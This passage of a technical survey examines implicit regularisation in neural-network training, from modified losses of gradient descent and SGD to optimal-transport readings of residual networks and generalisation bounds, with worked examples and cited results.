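Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this formula in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, which gave the effect its name. The error per step falls from order $\eta^2$ to order $\eta^3$, and the error over a fixed training time from order $\eta$ to order $\eta^2$. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes the result as a bias towards paths with low gradient norms.

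This effect can still be written as a cost on paths. Completing the square works for any smooth loss, so we can replace $L$ with $\tilde L$. To first order in $\eta$, the slope term $\tfrac12|\nabla L|^2$ gains $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\,g\cdot Hg$, which raises the cost of paths through places where the loss is both steep and sharply curved. The same holds for a wide layer in the mean-field limit, where the modified loss is $F+\tfrac{\eta}{4}G^2$.

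In infinite time, perfect fits still have equal cost after the correction. The gradient of $\tilde L$ is $(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}H)g$, which is zero wherever $g$ is, so moving along the zero-loss set still adds nothing to the slope-weighted distance.

### Why a proximal step has the opposite sign

By the same expansion, a proximal step leads to $\theta-\eta g+\eta^2Hg$. The correction to the velocity is now $+\tfrac12Hg$, so the matching flow descends $L-\tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$. At this order, gradient flow lies halfway between the two methods. In a convex valley, the gradient shrinks on the way down. Gradient descent uses the steeper gradient from the start of the step and goes further than the flow, while the proximal step uses the shallower gradient at the end and falls short of it.

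Halmos and Hanin (2025), in *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme*, proved the corresponding result for distributions. With step size $\eta$, the JKO scheme, which takes proximal steps in $W_2$, follows the $W_2$ gradient flow of

$$F-\frac{\eta}{4}G^2,$$

where $G$ is the slope of $F$, with an error of order $\eta^2$ over a fixed time. They assume distributions with densities and sufficiently smooth flows, so the theorem does not formally cover a finite set of neurons.

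For the quadratic loss $\tfrac12h\theta^2$, every method multiplies $\theta$ by a fixed number per step. The modified losses are $\tfrac12h(1\pm\tfrac12\eta h)\theta^2$, with the plus sign for gradient descent. (Halmos and Hanin print the factor as $1\pm2\eta h$, but their own formula for the modified loss gives $\tfrac12$ in place of 2.)

| $\eta h$ | Gradient descent | Flow on $L+\frac{\eta}{4}\lvert\nabla L\rvert^2$ | Gradient flow | Proximal step | Flow on $L-\frac{\eta}{4}\lvert\nabla L\rvert^2$ |
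|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.607 | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 0.607 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.018 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

The corrected flows are accurate for small steps but fail at $\eta h=2$. There, gradient descent jumps back and forth across the minimum forever, although its modified loss predicts rapid convergence. The proximal step still converges, but its modified loss is flat, so it predicts no movement.

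Unlike the quadratic, which treats each particle separately, negative entropy depends on the whole distribution. Its $W_2$ gradient flow is the heat equation. Starting from a standard Gaussian with $\eta=0.1$, one JKO step gives a standard deviation of 1.0916, compared with 1.0954 for the heat equation and 1.0913 for the corrected flow. In tests on three-dimensional Gaussians, Halmos and Hanin found that the correction improved the order of accuracy by 0.925 in $W_2$ distance, 0.996 in the mean and 0.995 in the covariance, where the theory predicts 1.

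A large step of gradient descent may also fail to be an optimal transport plan. Suppose a cloud of particles is symmetric about the minimum of the quadratic and $\eta h=2$. Every particle at $\theta$ jumps to $-\theta$, but the distribution does not change, so the $W_2$ distance between the distributions before and after the step is zero. In one dimension, a step on this loss is an optimal transport plan only if $\eta h\le1$, because a larger step reverses the order of the particles.

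### What a larger step does to the end point

The modified loss has the same zero-loss solutions as the original, but a flow on it can reach a different one. In the model $\theta_1\theta_2x$ with input and target 1, gradient flow conserves $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$. With error $r=1-\theta_1\theta_2$, a step of gradient descent multiplies this difference by

$$1-\eta^2r^2 .$$

Each step therefore makes the two weights slightly more equal. From $(1.5,0)$, the difference starts at 2.25.

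| $\eta$ | End point | Final difference of squares | First-order prediction | Curvature at the end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | (1.622, 0.617) | 2.250 | 2.250 | 3.010 |
| 0.1 | (1.607, 0.622) | 2.196 | 2.203 | 2.970 |
| 0.3 | (1.561, 0.641) | 2.027 | 2.108 | 2.847 |
| 0.5 | (1.465, 0.683) | 1.680 | 2.014 | 2.612 |
| 0.7 | (1.225, 0.816) | 0.834 | 1.919 | 2.167 |

With larger steps, gradient descent ends closer to $(1,1)$, where the curvature across the valley, $\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2$, is smallest. The first-order prediction, obtained by accumulating the correction along the gradient flow path, captures most of the shift at $\eta=0.1$ and less than half of it at $\eta=0.5$. Barrett and Dherin also found, in a similar two-weight experiment, that larger learning rates led to solutions of smaller norm.

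They then trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training image, those trained with larger learning rates had smaller squared gradients and higher test accuracy. Comparing runs at a fixed number of steps or a fixed training time gave consistent results. But the learning rate also changes other things, so this correlation does not isolate the penalty's effect.

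To test the penalty separately, they added a multiple of $|\nabla L|^2$ to the loss explicitly, which raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by more than 12%. This shows that a gradient penalty can help, but they could choose its strength freely, while ordinary training is limited to $\eta/4$. They also caution that the implicit penalty doesn't help gradient descent escape from local minima, since every local minimum of $L$ is also one of $\tilde L$.

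### Random batches

Suppose we split the data into $m$ batches with gradients $g_k$ and second-derivative matrices $H_k$, and take one step on each in random order. By the time training uses batch $k$, earlier steps have changed its gradient by $-\eta H_kg_j$ for each batch $j$ that came before. Batch $j$ comes before batch $k$ in half of all orders, so the average second-order displacement over the pass is

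$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{j\ne k}H_kg_j .$$

Gradient flow over the same time gives the same sum with the pairs $j=k$ included. The missing terms are $-\tfrac12\eta^2\sum_kH_kg_k=-\tfrac14\eta^2\nabla\sum_k|g_k|^2$, so the average path follows gradient flow on

$$L+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_k|g_k|^2=L+\frac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_k|g_k-\nabla L|^2 .$$

The last term penalises the variance of the gradient across batches. If two batches have gradients 3 and −1 along a single weight, the full gradient is 1 and the full-batch penalty is $\eta/4$. The average squared batch gradient is 5, so the mini-batch penalty is five times as large. With small random batches, the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so the term scales with the learning rate divided by the batch size.

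Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) proved this result in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They point out that the learning rate with the highest test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss, which convergence bounds cannot explain. In their experiments, adding the penalty explicitly improved the test accuracy of runs with small learning rates.

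The average path therefore still minimises a cost, with the modified loss in place of $L$, but individual runs scatter around that path and do not minimise the cost. The derivation also requires the weights to move little during a pass through the data. Under squared error, the gradient of every example is zero at a perfect fit, so the penalty on disagreement between gradients is zero there too. In a linear model, the penalty changes only the path, since SGD still ends at the fit nearest the start.

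### Noisy labels

Noise in the labels does not vanish at a perfect fit. *Implicit Regularization for Deep Neural Networks Driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like Process* considers SGD under squared error with fresh, independent noise added to the labels at every step. Near any solution with zero training error, the noise acts like a penalty equal to a multiple of

$$R(\theta)=\sum_i|\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)|^2 ,$$

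the total sensitivity of the outputs on the training inputs to the weights. The result holds for any depth, width and activation function.

The product model shows how this happens. If the target is $1+\xi$, with noise $\xi$ of variance $\sigma^2$, each step multiplies $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$ by $1-\eta^2(r+\xi)^2$. Once the network fits the true target, $r$ is close to zero but the noise remains, so the difference keeps shrinking. With $\eta=\sigma=0.1$, the difference halves about every 6,000 steps, and the weights drift along the curve of perfect fits towards $(1,1)$. To leading order, this is gradient flow along the curve on $\tfrac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$, which is a multiple of $R$.

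We can write this drift as a cost on paths within the set of perfect fits by completing the square with $\tfrac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}R$ in place of the loss. Unlike the slope-weighted distance, this cost distinguishes perfect fits from one another. It depends on the labels only through the requirement that the network fit them.

Label noise and gradient flow can lead to different fits. In the diagonal network with $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ and a single training input $x$, the smallest $R$ for given coefficients is $2\sum_ix_i^2|\beta_i|$. For the input $(1,2)$ with target 5, this is 20 at $(0,2.5)$, 18 at $(1,2)$ and 10 at $(5,0)$. Label noise therefore slowly moves the network to $(5,0)$, which predicts 5 for the new input $(1,0)$. Gradient flow from a tiny initialisation ends near $(0,2.5)$ and predicts almost 0. Both solutions are sparse, but the label-noise penalty weights each coefficient by the square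 of its input coordinate. If all coordinates have the same mean square over the training set, the penalty reduces to the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm.

### Diagonal networks and the effective initialisation

Under gradient flow, each coordinate of a diagonal network conserves a quantity of size $c_i$, and the values of $c_i$ determine the potential that training minimises. Finite steps shrink these values. If $s_i=-\partial L/\partial\beta_i$ on the current batch, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies $c_i$ by $1-\eta^2s_i^2$ and adds $\operatorname{artanh}(\eta s_i)$ to $\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2\beta_i/c_i)$. Gradient flow would add $\eta s_i$ instead, which differs only at third order in $\eta s_i$. Training therefore ends close to the minimiser of the same potential with the final $c_i$ in place of the initial ones, as if it had started from smaller weights.

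Smaller initial weights usually lead to sparser solutions, but only if the $c_i$ shrink about equally. With the input $(1,2)$, target 5 and $\alpha=0.1$, every $c_i$ starts at 0.02. Gradient flow ends at $(0.110,2.445)$, while gradient descent with $\eta=0.02$ ends at $(0.124,2.438)$, further from the $\ell_1$ solution $(0,2.5)$. The second coefficient receives larger gradients, so $c_2$ falls to 0.011 while $c_1$ falls only to 0.017. A smaller $c_i$ raises the cost of its coefficient, so this uneven shrinkage penalises the second coefficient, which the sparse solution needs.

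Random batches can spread the shrinkage more evenly, because gradients on single examples fluctuate in every coordinate, including unneeded ones. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2021) reports that SGD reached a lower validation loss than gradient descent at every initialisation scale tested. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) extends the analysis of two-layer networks to large steps.

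Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, treat any number of layers, all starting from equal weights. With three layers and $\beta_i=u_i^3$, a step changes the reciprocal of the weight to

$$\frac{1}{u_i}+3\eta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}+9\eta^2\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta_i}\Big)^2u_i+\dots$$

The term of order $\eta$ is the mirror step. The term of order $\eta^2$ is never negative and accumulates over the run, so the network ends as though $1/u_i$ had started larger, meaning the initial weight had been smaller.

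If the steps are small enough, gradient descent provably converges to the perfect fit closest to an altered starting point, as measured by the Bregman divergence of gradient flow. The size of the alteration is at most proportional to the largest step. Earlier results for deep networks required exponentially small steps. SGD also provably converges, with probability 1.

The altered start gives the coefficients unequal weights in the $\ell_1$ norm. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut note that this does not directly promote sparsity, because the coefficients that moved most receive the largest weights. In their simulations, gradient descent with $\eta=0.005$ still recovered a vector with three non-zero entries out of 100 from 20 measurements. The alteration grew linearly with the step size, as predicted, and runs converged even with steps larger than the theorem allows.

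The change to the cost depends on the gradients along the whole trajectory, so we can calculate it exactly only after training. The limit still minimises a divergence but, unlike under gradient flow, the starting point of that divergence depends on the labels.

### Training at the edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that when networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

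A function of two weights shows how the curvature can hover:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12yx^2+\tfrac12(6-y)^2 .$$

The curvature along $x$ is $y$, and gradient flow from small $x$ and $y=2$ goes to the minimum at $(0,6)$. With $\eta=0.4$, the stability limit on the curvature is $2/\eta=5$, so that minimum is unstable for gradient descent. As $y$ rises above 5, $x$ begins to jump from side to side in growing jumps. These push $y$ back down, because the gradient along $y$ contains $\tfrac12x^2$. Gradient descent settles into alternating between $(\sqrt2,5)$ and $(-\sqrt2,5)$. The modified loss $\tilde L$ predicts convergence to $(0,6)$ because the small-step expansion cannot represent the jumps.

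We can instead follow the average position. Let $S(\theta)$ be the largest curvature, and suppose the weights jump a distance $a$ to either side of the average along that direction. By Taylor expansion, the average gradient is $\nabla L+\tfrac12a^2\nabla S$, so the average position moves according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L-\tfrac12a^2\nabla S .$$

When $S$ is below $2/\eta$, $a$ is zero. When $S$ reaches $2/\eta$, $a^2$ is just large enough to stop $S$ from rising further. In the example, $a^2$ is 2, which balances the pull of $6-y=1$ at $y=5$. Cohen, Alex Damian and colleagues named such averaged paths central flows in 2024. Their derivation is heuristic, but they found that central flows accurately predicted the long-run course of training in several kinds of network.

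With one unstable direction, the extra term removes exactly the part of the descent direction that would raise $S$ above the limit, so the central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where $S\le2/\eta$. If the boundary of this region is smooth, completing the square still shows that the central flow minimises a cost among all paths that stay inside the region. This cost is the same as for gradient flow, except that the slope counts only directions that the constraint permits. The step size enters the cost through this constraint.

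The weights themselves do not minimise such a cost. In the example, each jump covers a distance of $2\sqrt2$ in a time of 0.4, which uses 20 units of kinetic energy, but the loss stays at 5.5. The energy–dissipation identity, under which kinetic energy equals the fall in the loss, therefore fails. The average position has stopped at $(0,5)$, where the loss is 0.5, and uses no kinetic energy.

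## Kinetic energy across the layers of a residual network

The results so far concern how the weights move during training. The other reading of transport concerns how the data move through the layers, with depth treated as time. Some researchers argue that training keeps the distance the data move short.

### Blocks as steps

A residual network with $K$ layers, or blocks, computes

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+v_k(x_k),\qquad k=0,\dots,K-1 .$$

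If the whole network takes one unit of time, each block lasts $1/K$ and moves its input at velocity $Kv_k$. The kinetic energy of one input is then

$$\frac1K\sum_k|Kv_k(x_k)|^2=K\sum_k|v_k(x_k)|^2 .$$

The kinetic energy of a residual network with $K$ blocks is $K$ times the sum of its squared block outputs, averaged over the inputs. This is the energy in the Benamou–Brenier formula for a flow cut into $K$ steps. At a fixed depth, a network with small squared block outputs has low energy. If two blocks take an input from 0 to 3 in equal steps of 1.5, the energy is 9, the squared displacement. If the steps are 6.5 and −3.5, the input still ends at 3, but the energy is 109.

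### Training time and depth

Suppose the two blocks add trainable weights $a$ and $b$ to every input, and the loss is $\frac12(a+b-3)^2$. The weights have the same gradient, so gradient flow changes them by equal amounts.

| Start $(a,b)$ | End $(a,b)$ | Distance moved by the weights | Energy of the weights during training | Energy of the data across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 4.5 | 9 |
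| (5, −5) | (6.5, −3.5) | 2.12 | 4.5 | 109 |

Both runs end at the perfect fit nearest their start, and in both the kinetic energy of the weights equals the fall in the loss. The earlier results therefore hold equally for both, yet the data's kinetic energy across the layers is twelve times as large in the second network. This energy depends only on the final weights, whereas the earlier results concern how training reached them. Conditional optimal transport likewise measures the distance between two sets of weights, not how far the data travel.

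Starting from zero gives the least energy in this special case because each block's weight is also its displacement. If the blocks instead multiply their input by $1+p_1$ and $1+p_2$, and the network has to map 1 to 4, gradient flow from $p_1=p_2=0$ keeps the two weights equal and ends at $p_1=p_2=1$. The resulting path 1, 2, 4 has an energy of 10, while the path 1, 2.5, 4 has an energy of 9.

### Energy and test accuracy

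In *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020) trained convolutional networks with nine residual blocks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the type and scale of the random initial weights and measured each trained network's transport cost, the sum of squared block outputs, on test images. Networks with lower transport cost had higher test accuracy on both data sets.

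They call this tendency a low-energy bias. They explain it by saying that small initial weights make the block outputs small and that gradient descent does not change them much. Likewise, in the two-number example, training from $(5,-5)$ raises the energy only from 100 to 109. On this account, the bias comes mostly from the initialisation. The experiment cannot show that low energy causes good accuracy, because the scale of the initial weights also affects other things, including how much the features change during training.

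A smaller experiment tested the energy more directly by training networks to separate two concentric circles of points. A carefully initialised network reached 100% test accuracy, while networks with much larger initial weights averaged 98% and moved the points chaotically. With the same large initial weights, adding the transport cost to the loss as a penalty raised the average to 99.7%. This gain depended on batch normalisation. Without it, the penalty left accuracy at about 90%, and adjusting the penalty's strength during training lowered accuracy to 79%.

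### Least action as a training problem

Karkar and colleagues then turned this observation into an optimisation problem. They look for a map $T$ and a classifier that together solve the task with zero loss, with the mean squared displacement $|T(x)-x|^2$ as small as possible. They prove that a minimum exists and that an optimal transport map attains it. Minimising the energy of a continuous flow gives the same minimum.

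The minimiser need not be unique, because the task does not fix where the data must end up. For example, if an input at 0 is classified correctly at either −1 or 1, moving it to either point has the same transport cost. The proof assumes that some finite arrangement of the data has exactly zero loss. Cross-entropy, which is used in the experiments, never reaches zero at finite outputs, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. Requiring a fixed margin instead of zero loss would avoid this problem.

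They also show that the optimal map is fairly smooth when the inputs have a bounded density on a bounded region. It is differentiable almost everywhere. If it has no singularities, there are constants $M$ and $\eta$, with $0<\eta\le1$, such that

$$|T(x)-T(y)|\le M|x-y|^\eta$$

outside small exceptional sets. Nearby inputs therefore stay close together except across certain boundaries, which a classifier needs in order to pull classes apart. The theorem gives no values for $M$ and $\eta$, so it does not bound the test error. It extends to a trained network only if the network's map is already close to an optimal one.

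In practice, the training objective is the loss plus the transport cost divided by a number $\lambda$. Every few batches, $\lambda$ increases by an amount proportional to the current loss, so the penalty weakens as training proceeds. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Training examples | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 56.4 | 70.0 |
| MNIST | 200 | 74.9 | 82.0 |
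| MNIST | 500 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100, larger network (ResNeXt-50) | 50,000 | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The penalty helped most on very small MNIST training sets, but it hurt on the smallest CIFAR-10 set. For both methods, each score is the highest test accuracy at any epoch, which amounts to using the test set for early stopping. All the runs used weight decay, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks started from very small weights. If these had already minimised the kinetic energy, the penalty would have had no further effect.

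### Kinetic penalties in continuous depth

A neural ODE replaces the residual blocks with a differential equation, and a numerical solver chooses the steps. Finlay and colleagues used such models to map images to a standard Gaussian distribution. Many flows do this equally well, but some follow winding paths or change speed abruptly, which forces the solver to take tiny steps.

They penalised the spatial derivatives of the velocity as well as the kinetic energy, because the kinetic term straightens only the paths of the training images. With both penalties, training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.3 to 31.8 hours, while the fit hardly changed (3.38 bits per dimension against 3.36; lower is better). Gradient descent alone did not keep these flows simple. When they removed both penalties on MNIST and used a fixed-step solver, training became unstable and failed before epoch 50.

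Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, applied a kinetic penalty of strength $\lambda$ to transformers. They prove that, if the velocity can be any function and the loss is convex in the final representation, the best velocity is unique exactly when $\lambda>0$. The case of a single input shows why. A path from $x_0$ to $x_1$ in time $T$ has an energy of at least $|x_1-x_0|^2/T$, so the problem reduces to minimising

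$$G(x_1)+\frac{\lambda}{2T}|x_1-x_0|^2 ,$$

where $G$ is the loss. The input therefore takes one proximal step of size $T/\lambda$, in a straight line. When $\lambda=0$, every path to a minimum of $G$ is equally good, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect a short one.

Three of their experiments separate the penalty from the change of architecture. The table again gives test accuracy in per cent.

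| Task | Standard transformer | Continuous depth, no penalty | Continuous depth, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Cats and dogs | 77.6 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Film reviews | 83.9 | 82.7 | 84.6 |

The penalty itself added between 0.3 and 1.9 points. On MNIST, nearly all of the improvement came from the architecture.

### What weight decay favours

Most practical training includes weight decay, which limits the energy indirectly. *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space* (Gai and Zhang, 2021) considers blocks of the form $v(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1\sigma(x))$, where $\sigma$ is ReLU. The output has length at most $\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\,|x|$, so small weights imply small steps. Small weights do not guarantee small steps in a plain network, because a layer with zero weights sends every input $x$ to zero, moving it a distance $|x|$.

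From this they conclude that weight decay leads residual networks towards the path of least energy. But a path can have a small upper bound on its energy without having the least energy. Suppose a network with two blocks and one weight in each layer has to map 1 to 4. A block that multiplies its input by $1+p$ needs weights whose squares sum to at least $2p$, so the smallest total weight penalty is 4 for the path 1, 2, 4 and 4.2 for the path 1, 2.5, 4. Weight decay therefore favours the first path, although the second has less kinetic energy.

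Gai and Zhang also measured how straight the paths were. Their line-shape score is 1 for a straight path and higher for a bent one. On MNIST, a residual network with weight decay scored 1.12. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the representation size kept the same throughout each network, residual networks scored about 2.2 and plain networks about 6.1.

Their other measure is the share of inputs that an optimal assignment pairs with their own outputs, which was 0.96 on MNIST. This score can be high just because the data barely move. If no input moves further than half the smallest distance between two inputs, every input is at least as close to its own output as to any other, so the score is 1 whatever direction the network moves the data.

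Jacot and Kaiser (2024), in *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, worked out the cost exactly for leaky residual networks, in which each layer also shrinks the representation slightly. In continuous depth $p$, the activations $A$ on the training inputs follow

$$\frac{dA}{dp}=-\tilde L A+W_p\,\sigma(A),$$

where $\tilde L$ acts as the effective depth. The weight penalty is proportional to $\frac{1}{2\tilde L}\int_0^1\|W_p\|^2dp$. For any given path of the data, we can find the smallest weights that produce it, which turns the penalty into a cost on paths. For a single positive activation $a$ and no bias, $W=\tilde L+a'/a$, and the penalty becomes

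$$\frac{\tilde L}{2}+\ln\frac{a(1)}{a(0)}+\frac{1}{2\tilde L}\int_0^1\Big(\frac{a'}{a}\Big)^2dp .$$

The last term is a kinetic energy in $\ln a$ instead of $a$. On the best path from 1 to 4, the activation therefore grows at a constant relative rate, reaching 2 halfway as in the two-block example, and the weight is the same at every depth. Owhadi (2020), in *Do ideas have shape?*, had already shown that residual networks with a squared-weight penalty satisfy a least-action principle, and that the size of their weights is nearly constant across layers.

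The first term comes from maintaining the activation against the leak. With many activations, it becomes $\frac{\tilde L}{2}$ times what Jacot and Kaiser call the cost of identity, the squared size of the smallest weight matrix that reproduces the representation. For non-negative activations without bias, the cost of identity equals the representation's rank, so the first term is four times as large for a 20-dimensional representation as for a 5-dimensional one.

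As $\tilde L$ grows, the kinetic term shrinks and the cost of identity increases. In a deep network, the optimal path jumps quickly to a low-dimensional representation, stays there for most of the layers and jumps out again at the end, even if this makes the path much longer. Jacot and Kaiser derive the speed from a conserved quantity, the Hamiltonian, which is the kinetic term minus $\frac{\tilde L}{2}$ times the cost of identity. If the middle layers have dimension $k$, the speed elsewhere is about $\tilde L$ times the square root of the difference between the cost of identity and $k$. When they trained 50-layer networks on a function that maps 20 dimensions to 5 and back to 20, the middle layers settled at dimension 5.

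Weight decay can therefore produce the opposite of a straight path. The analysis describes minimisers of the penalised loss, not the route gradient descent takes to them. In practice the kinetic term and the cost of identity can both be infinite and cancel each other, so the theorem uses a slightly altered version of each.

### Training without a penalty

In *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) study gradient flow without weight decay. They start with the same random hidden weights in every layer and output weights of zero, so the layers initially do not move the data. With clipped gradients, the weights of neighbouring layers differ by at most order $1/L$ after any fixed training time, where $L$ is the number of layers, so the trained network approximates a neural ODE.

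The constant in this bound can grow exponentially with training time. Smoothness across layers also does not imply low kinetic energy, since data can follow a smooth but winding path. Marion and colleagues leave open whether the neural ODE that training finds minimises any measure of complexity.

*Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (Quemy, 2026) reports tests of two language models trained without a transport penalty, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. Quemy treated the token representations at each layer as a cloud of points and compared how the network moved them to the next layer with the optimal transport between the two clouds. He first subtracted the shift common to all tokens, because shifting every point by the same amount is always optimal and this shift made up much of the motion.

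With 4,000 sampled tokens in a 16-dimensional projection, the remaining cost was measurable at only four of the 12 layers in the smaller model and five of the 24 in the larger. In the other layers, the tokens moved too little compared with the gaps between them. The measurable layers were optimal to within the method's precision of 10–15%, except for the last layer of the smaller model, whose cost was 14–27% higher than necessary.

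Quemy also measured the rank correlation between the tokens' actual moves and their moves under the optimal plan. In the smaller model, training brought the last layer closer to optimal transport, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.86, and took the first layer further from it, lowering the correlation from 0.52 to 0.37. The last layer's correlation was already 0.64 before training because its map was almost linear.

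## How far the favoured cost explains performance on new data

A training method can keep a cost low, in the weights or across the layers, and still produce a network that predicts badly. The idea that implicit regularisation explains why networks predict well combines three claims:

1. Training favours solutions of low cost.
2. Solutions of low cost predict well.
3. Real networks predict well because training favours such solutions.

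The theorems so far support the first claim in simple models. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* reports that the third is commonly believed, but cautions that theoretical understanding of generalisation is still limited.

### What a small norm guarantees

Learning theory can turn a small norm into a guarantee. Take a linear model $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$, inputs of length at most $R$, and a loss that never changes by more than the output does. The gap between such a model's average loss on new data and on its $n$ training examples has a standard bound. Even for the model with the largest gap, it is on average at most

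$$\frac{2BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof measures how well these models can fit random labels $\epsilon_i=\pm1$. The vector $\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i$ typically has length at most $R\sqrt n$ because the signs mostly cancel, so a weight vector of length $B$ can agree with the labels by at most $BR/\sqrt n$ per example. With $B=R=1$ and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 0.02, however many weights the model has.

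Margins give a similar bound for classification. If we fix a margin $\gamma$ in advance, then with high probability the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus $2R/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ and a small term that depends on the confidence level. For wide two-layer ReLU networks, the variation norm replaces $\|w\|$, up to a constant factor, and the bound does not depend on the width.

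These bounds can be much smaller for real labels than for random ones. In the kernel regime, if the initial outputs are zero, the nearest perfect fit has squared norm $y^\top K^{-1}y$, where $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with labels $\pm1$ and $K(x,x)=1$, and $K$ has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of about 0.9. If the true labels lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 100, the squared norm is 10 and the bound is 0.2. Random labels lie almost entirely in the span of the other eigenvectors, so the squared norm is about 1,110 and the bound is 2.1, which is useless because always predicting zero has an absolute error of only 1.

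The guarantee therefore depends on whether the kernel favours the pattern in the real labels. It also requires a finite norm, but in Razin and Cohen's matrix-completion problem, every norm grows without limit as the loss tends to zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### When the smallest norm absorbs noise

The perfect fit with the smallest norm also fits the noise in the labels. Suppose that the inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the true weights have length 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 1. For $d>n+1$, the expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit, apart from the noise in the new label itself, is

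$$1-\frac nd+\frac{n}{d-n-1}.$$

The first part, $1-n/d$, comes from signal the fit missed, and the rest comes from noise it absorbed. The table uses 100 training examples.

| Weights $d$ | Missed signal | Absorbed noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.11 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

In this problem, the minimum-norm fit never does better than always predicting zero, which has an error of 1. Gradient descent from zero finds exactly the minimum-norm fit.

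The same rule works well with other inputs. Suppose that five coordinates of variance 1 carry the signal, and that 10,000 others have variance 1/10,000 each. The minimum-norm fit recovers the signal from the strong coordinates and uses the weak ones to fit the noise. At a new input, the noise adds an error of about $5/100$ through the strong coordinates and $100/10{,}000$ through the weak ones, or 0.06 in total. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model fits random labels in a similar way, with little effect on other predictions.

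The norm bound does not explain this success. Fitting the noise requires a squared norm of about $n$, because the weak coordinates have a total variance of 1. $B$ therefore grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the $\sqrt n$ in the bound. Here $R^2\approx6$, so the bound stays near $2\sqrt6\approx4.9$ as we collect more examples.

### Path length and stability

Acciaio and colleagues suggest another way the training path could lead to good predictions. A training method is stable if replacing one of the $M$ training examples hardly changes the trained network's loss on any input. Stability limits the generalisation gap because the loss on each training example is then about what it would have been if the example were new.

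They expect that replacing one example shifts the trained distribution of neurons by at most a constant times the length of the training path, divided by $M$. By the energy–dissipation identity, the kinetic energy equals the fall in the loss, which limits the path length, so

$$|\text{gap}|\ \le\ \frac CM\sqrt{T\,\big(F(\mu_0)-F(\mu_T)\big)} .$$

The paper introduces the estimate as heuristic, although it later calls the link to stability rigorous. It uses the estimate to conclude that low kinetic energy makes training more robust to changes in the data. But two runs that start at the same loss and both reach zero use the same kinetic energy, whatever their labels. The bound therefore differs between true and random labels only through the time they take to fit.

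In the kernel example, this is enough. Gradient flow fits a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ in a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, so random labels take about 111 times as long to fit as the true ones. The stability bound for random labels is then $\sqrt{111}\approx10.5$ times as large, the same factor as for the norm bound.

In real networks, the difference in time is much smaller. Zhang and colleagues reported that their networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels. For their Inception network, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. For the bound to grow in the same proportion, the network would have to take about 40 times as long to fit the random labels.

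The step from path length to stability also fails in a simple case. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and predicts the same number for every input. If all $M$ targets are 0, the weight never moves, so the path length is zero and the estimate implies perfect stability for any constant $C$. But if we replace one target with 1, the weight moves to $1/M$. Adding the length of this second path gives an estimate of only $C/M^2$ after the division by $M$, which is still too small once $M > C$.

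The estimate fails because replacing an example changes the velocity by $1/M$ times the difference between two *individual* gradients, whereas the path length depends on the average gradient. Individual gradients can be large while their average is close to zero, especially when labels conflict. A sounder argument would add up the individual gradients over time and bound how quickly two neighbouring runs drift apart. This drift can be exponential when the loss is not convex.

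### Good predictions without a regulariser to explain them

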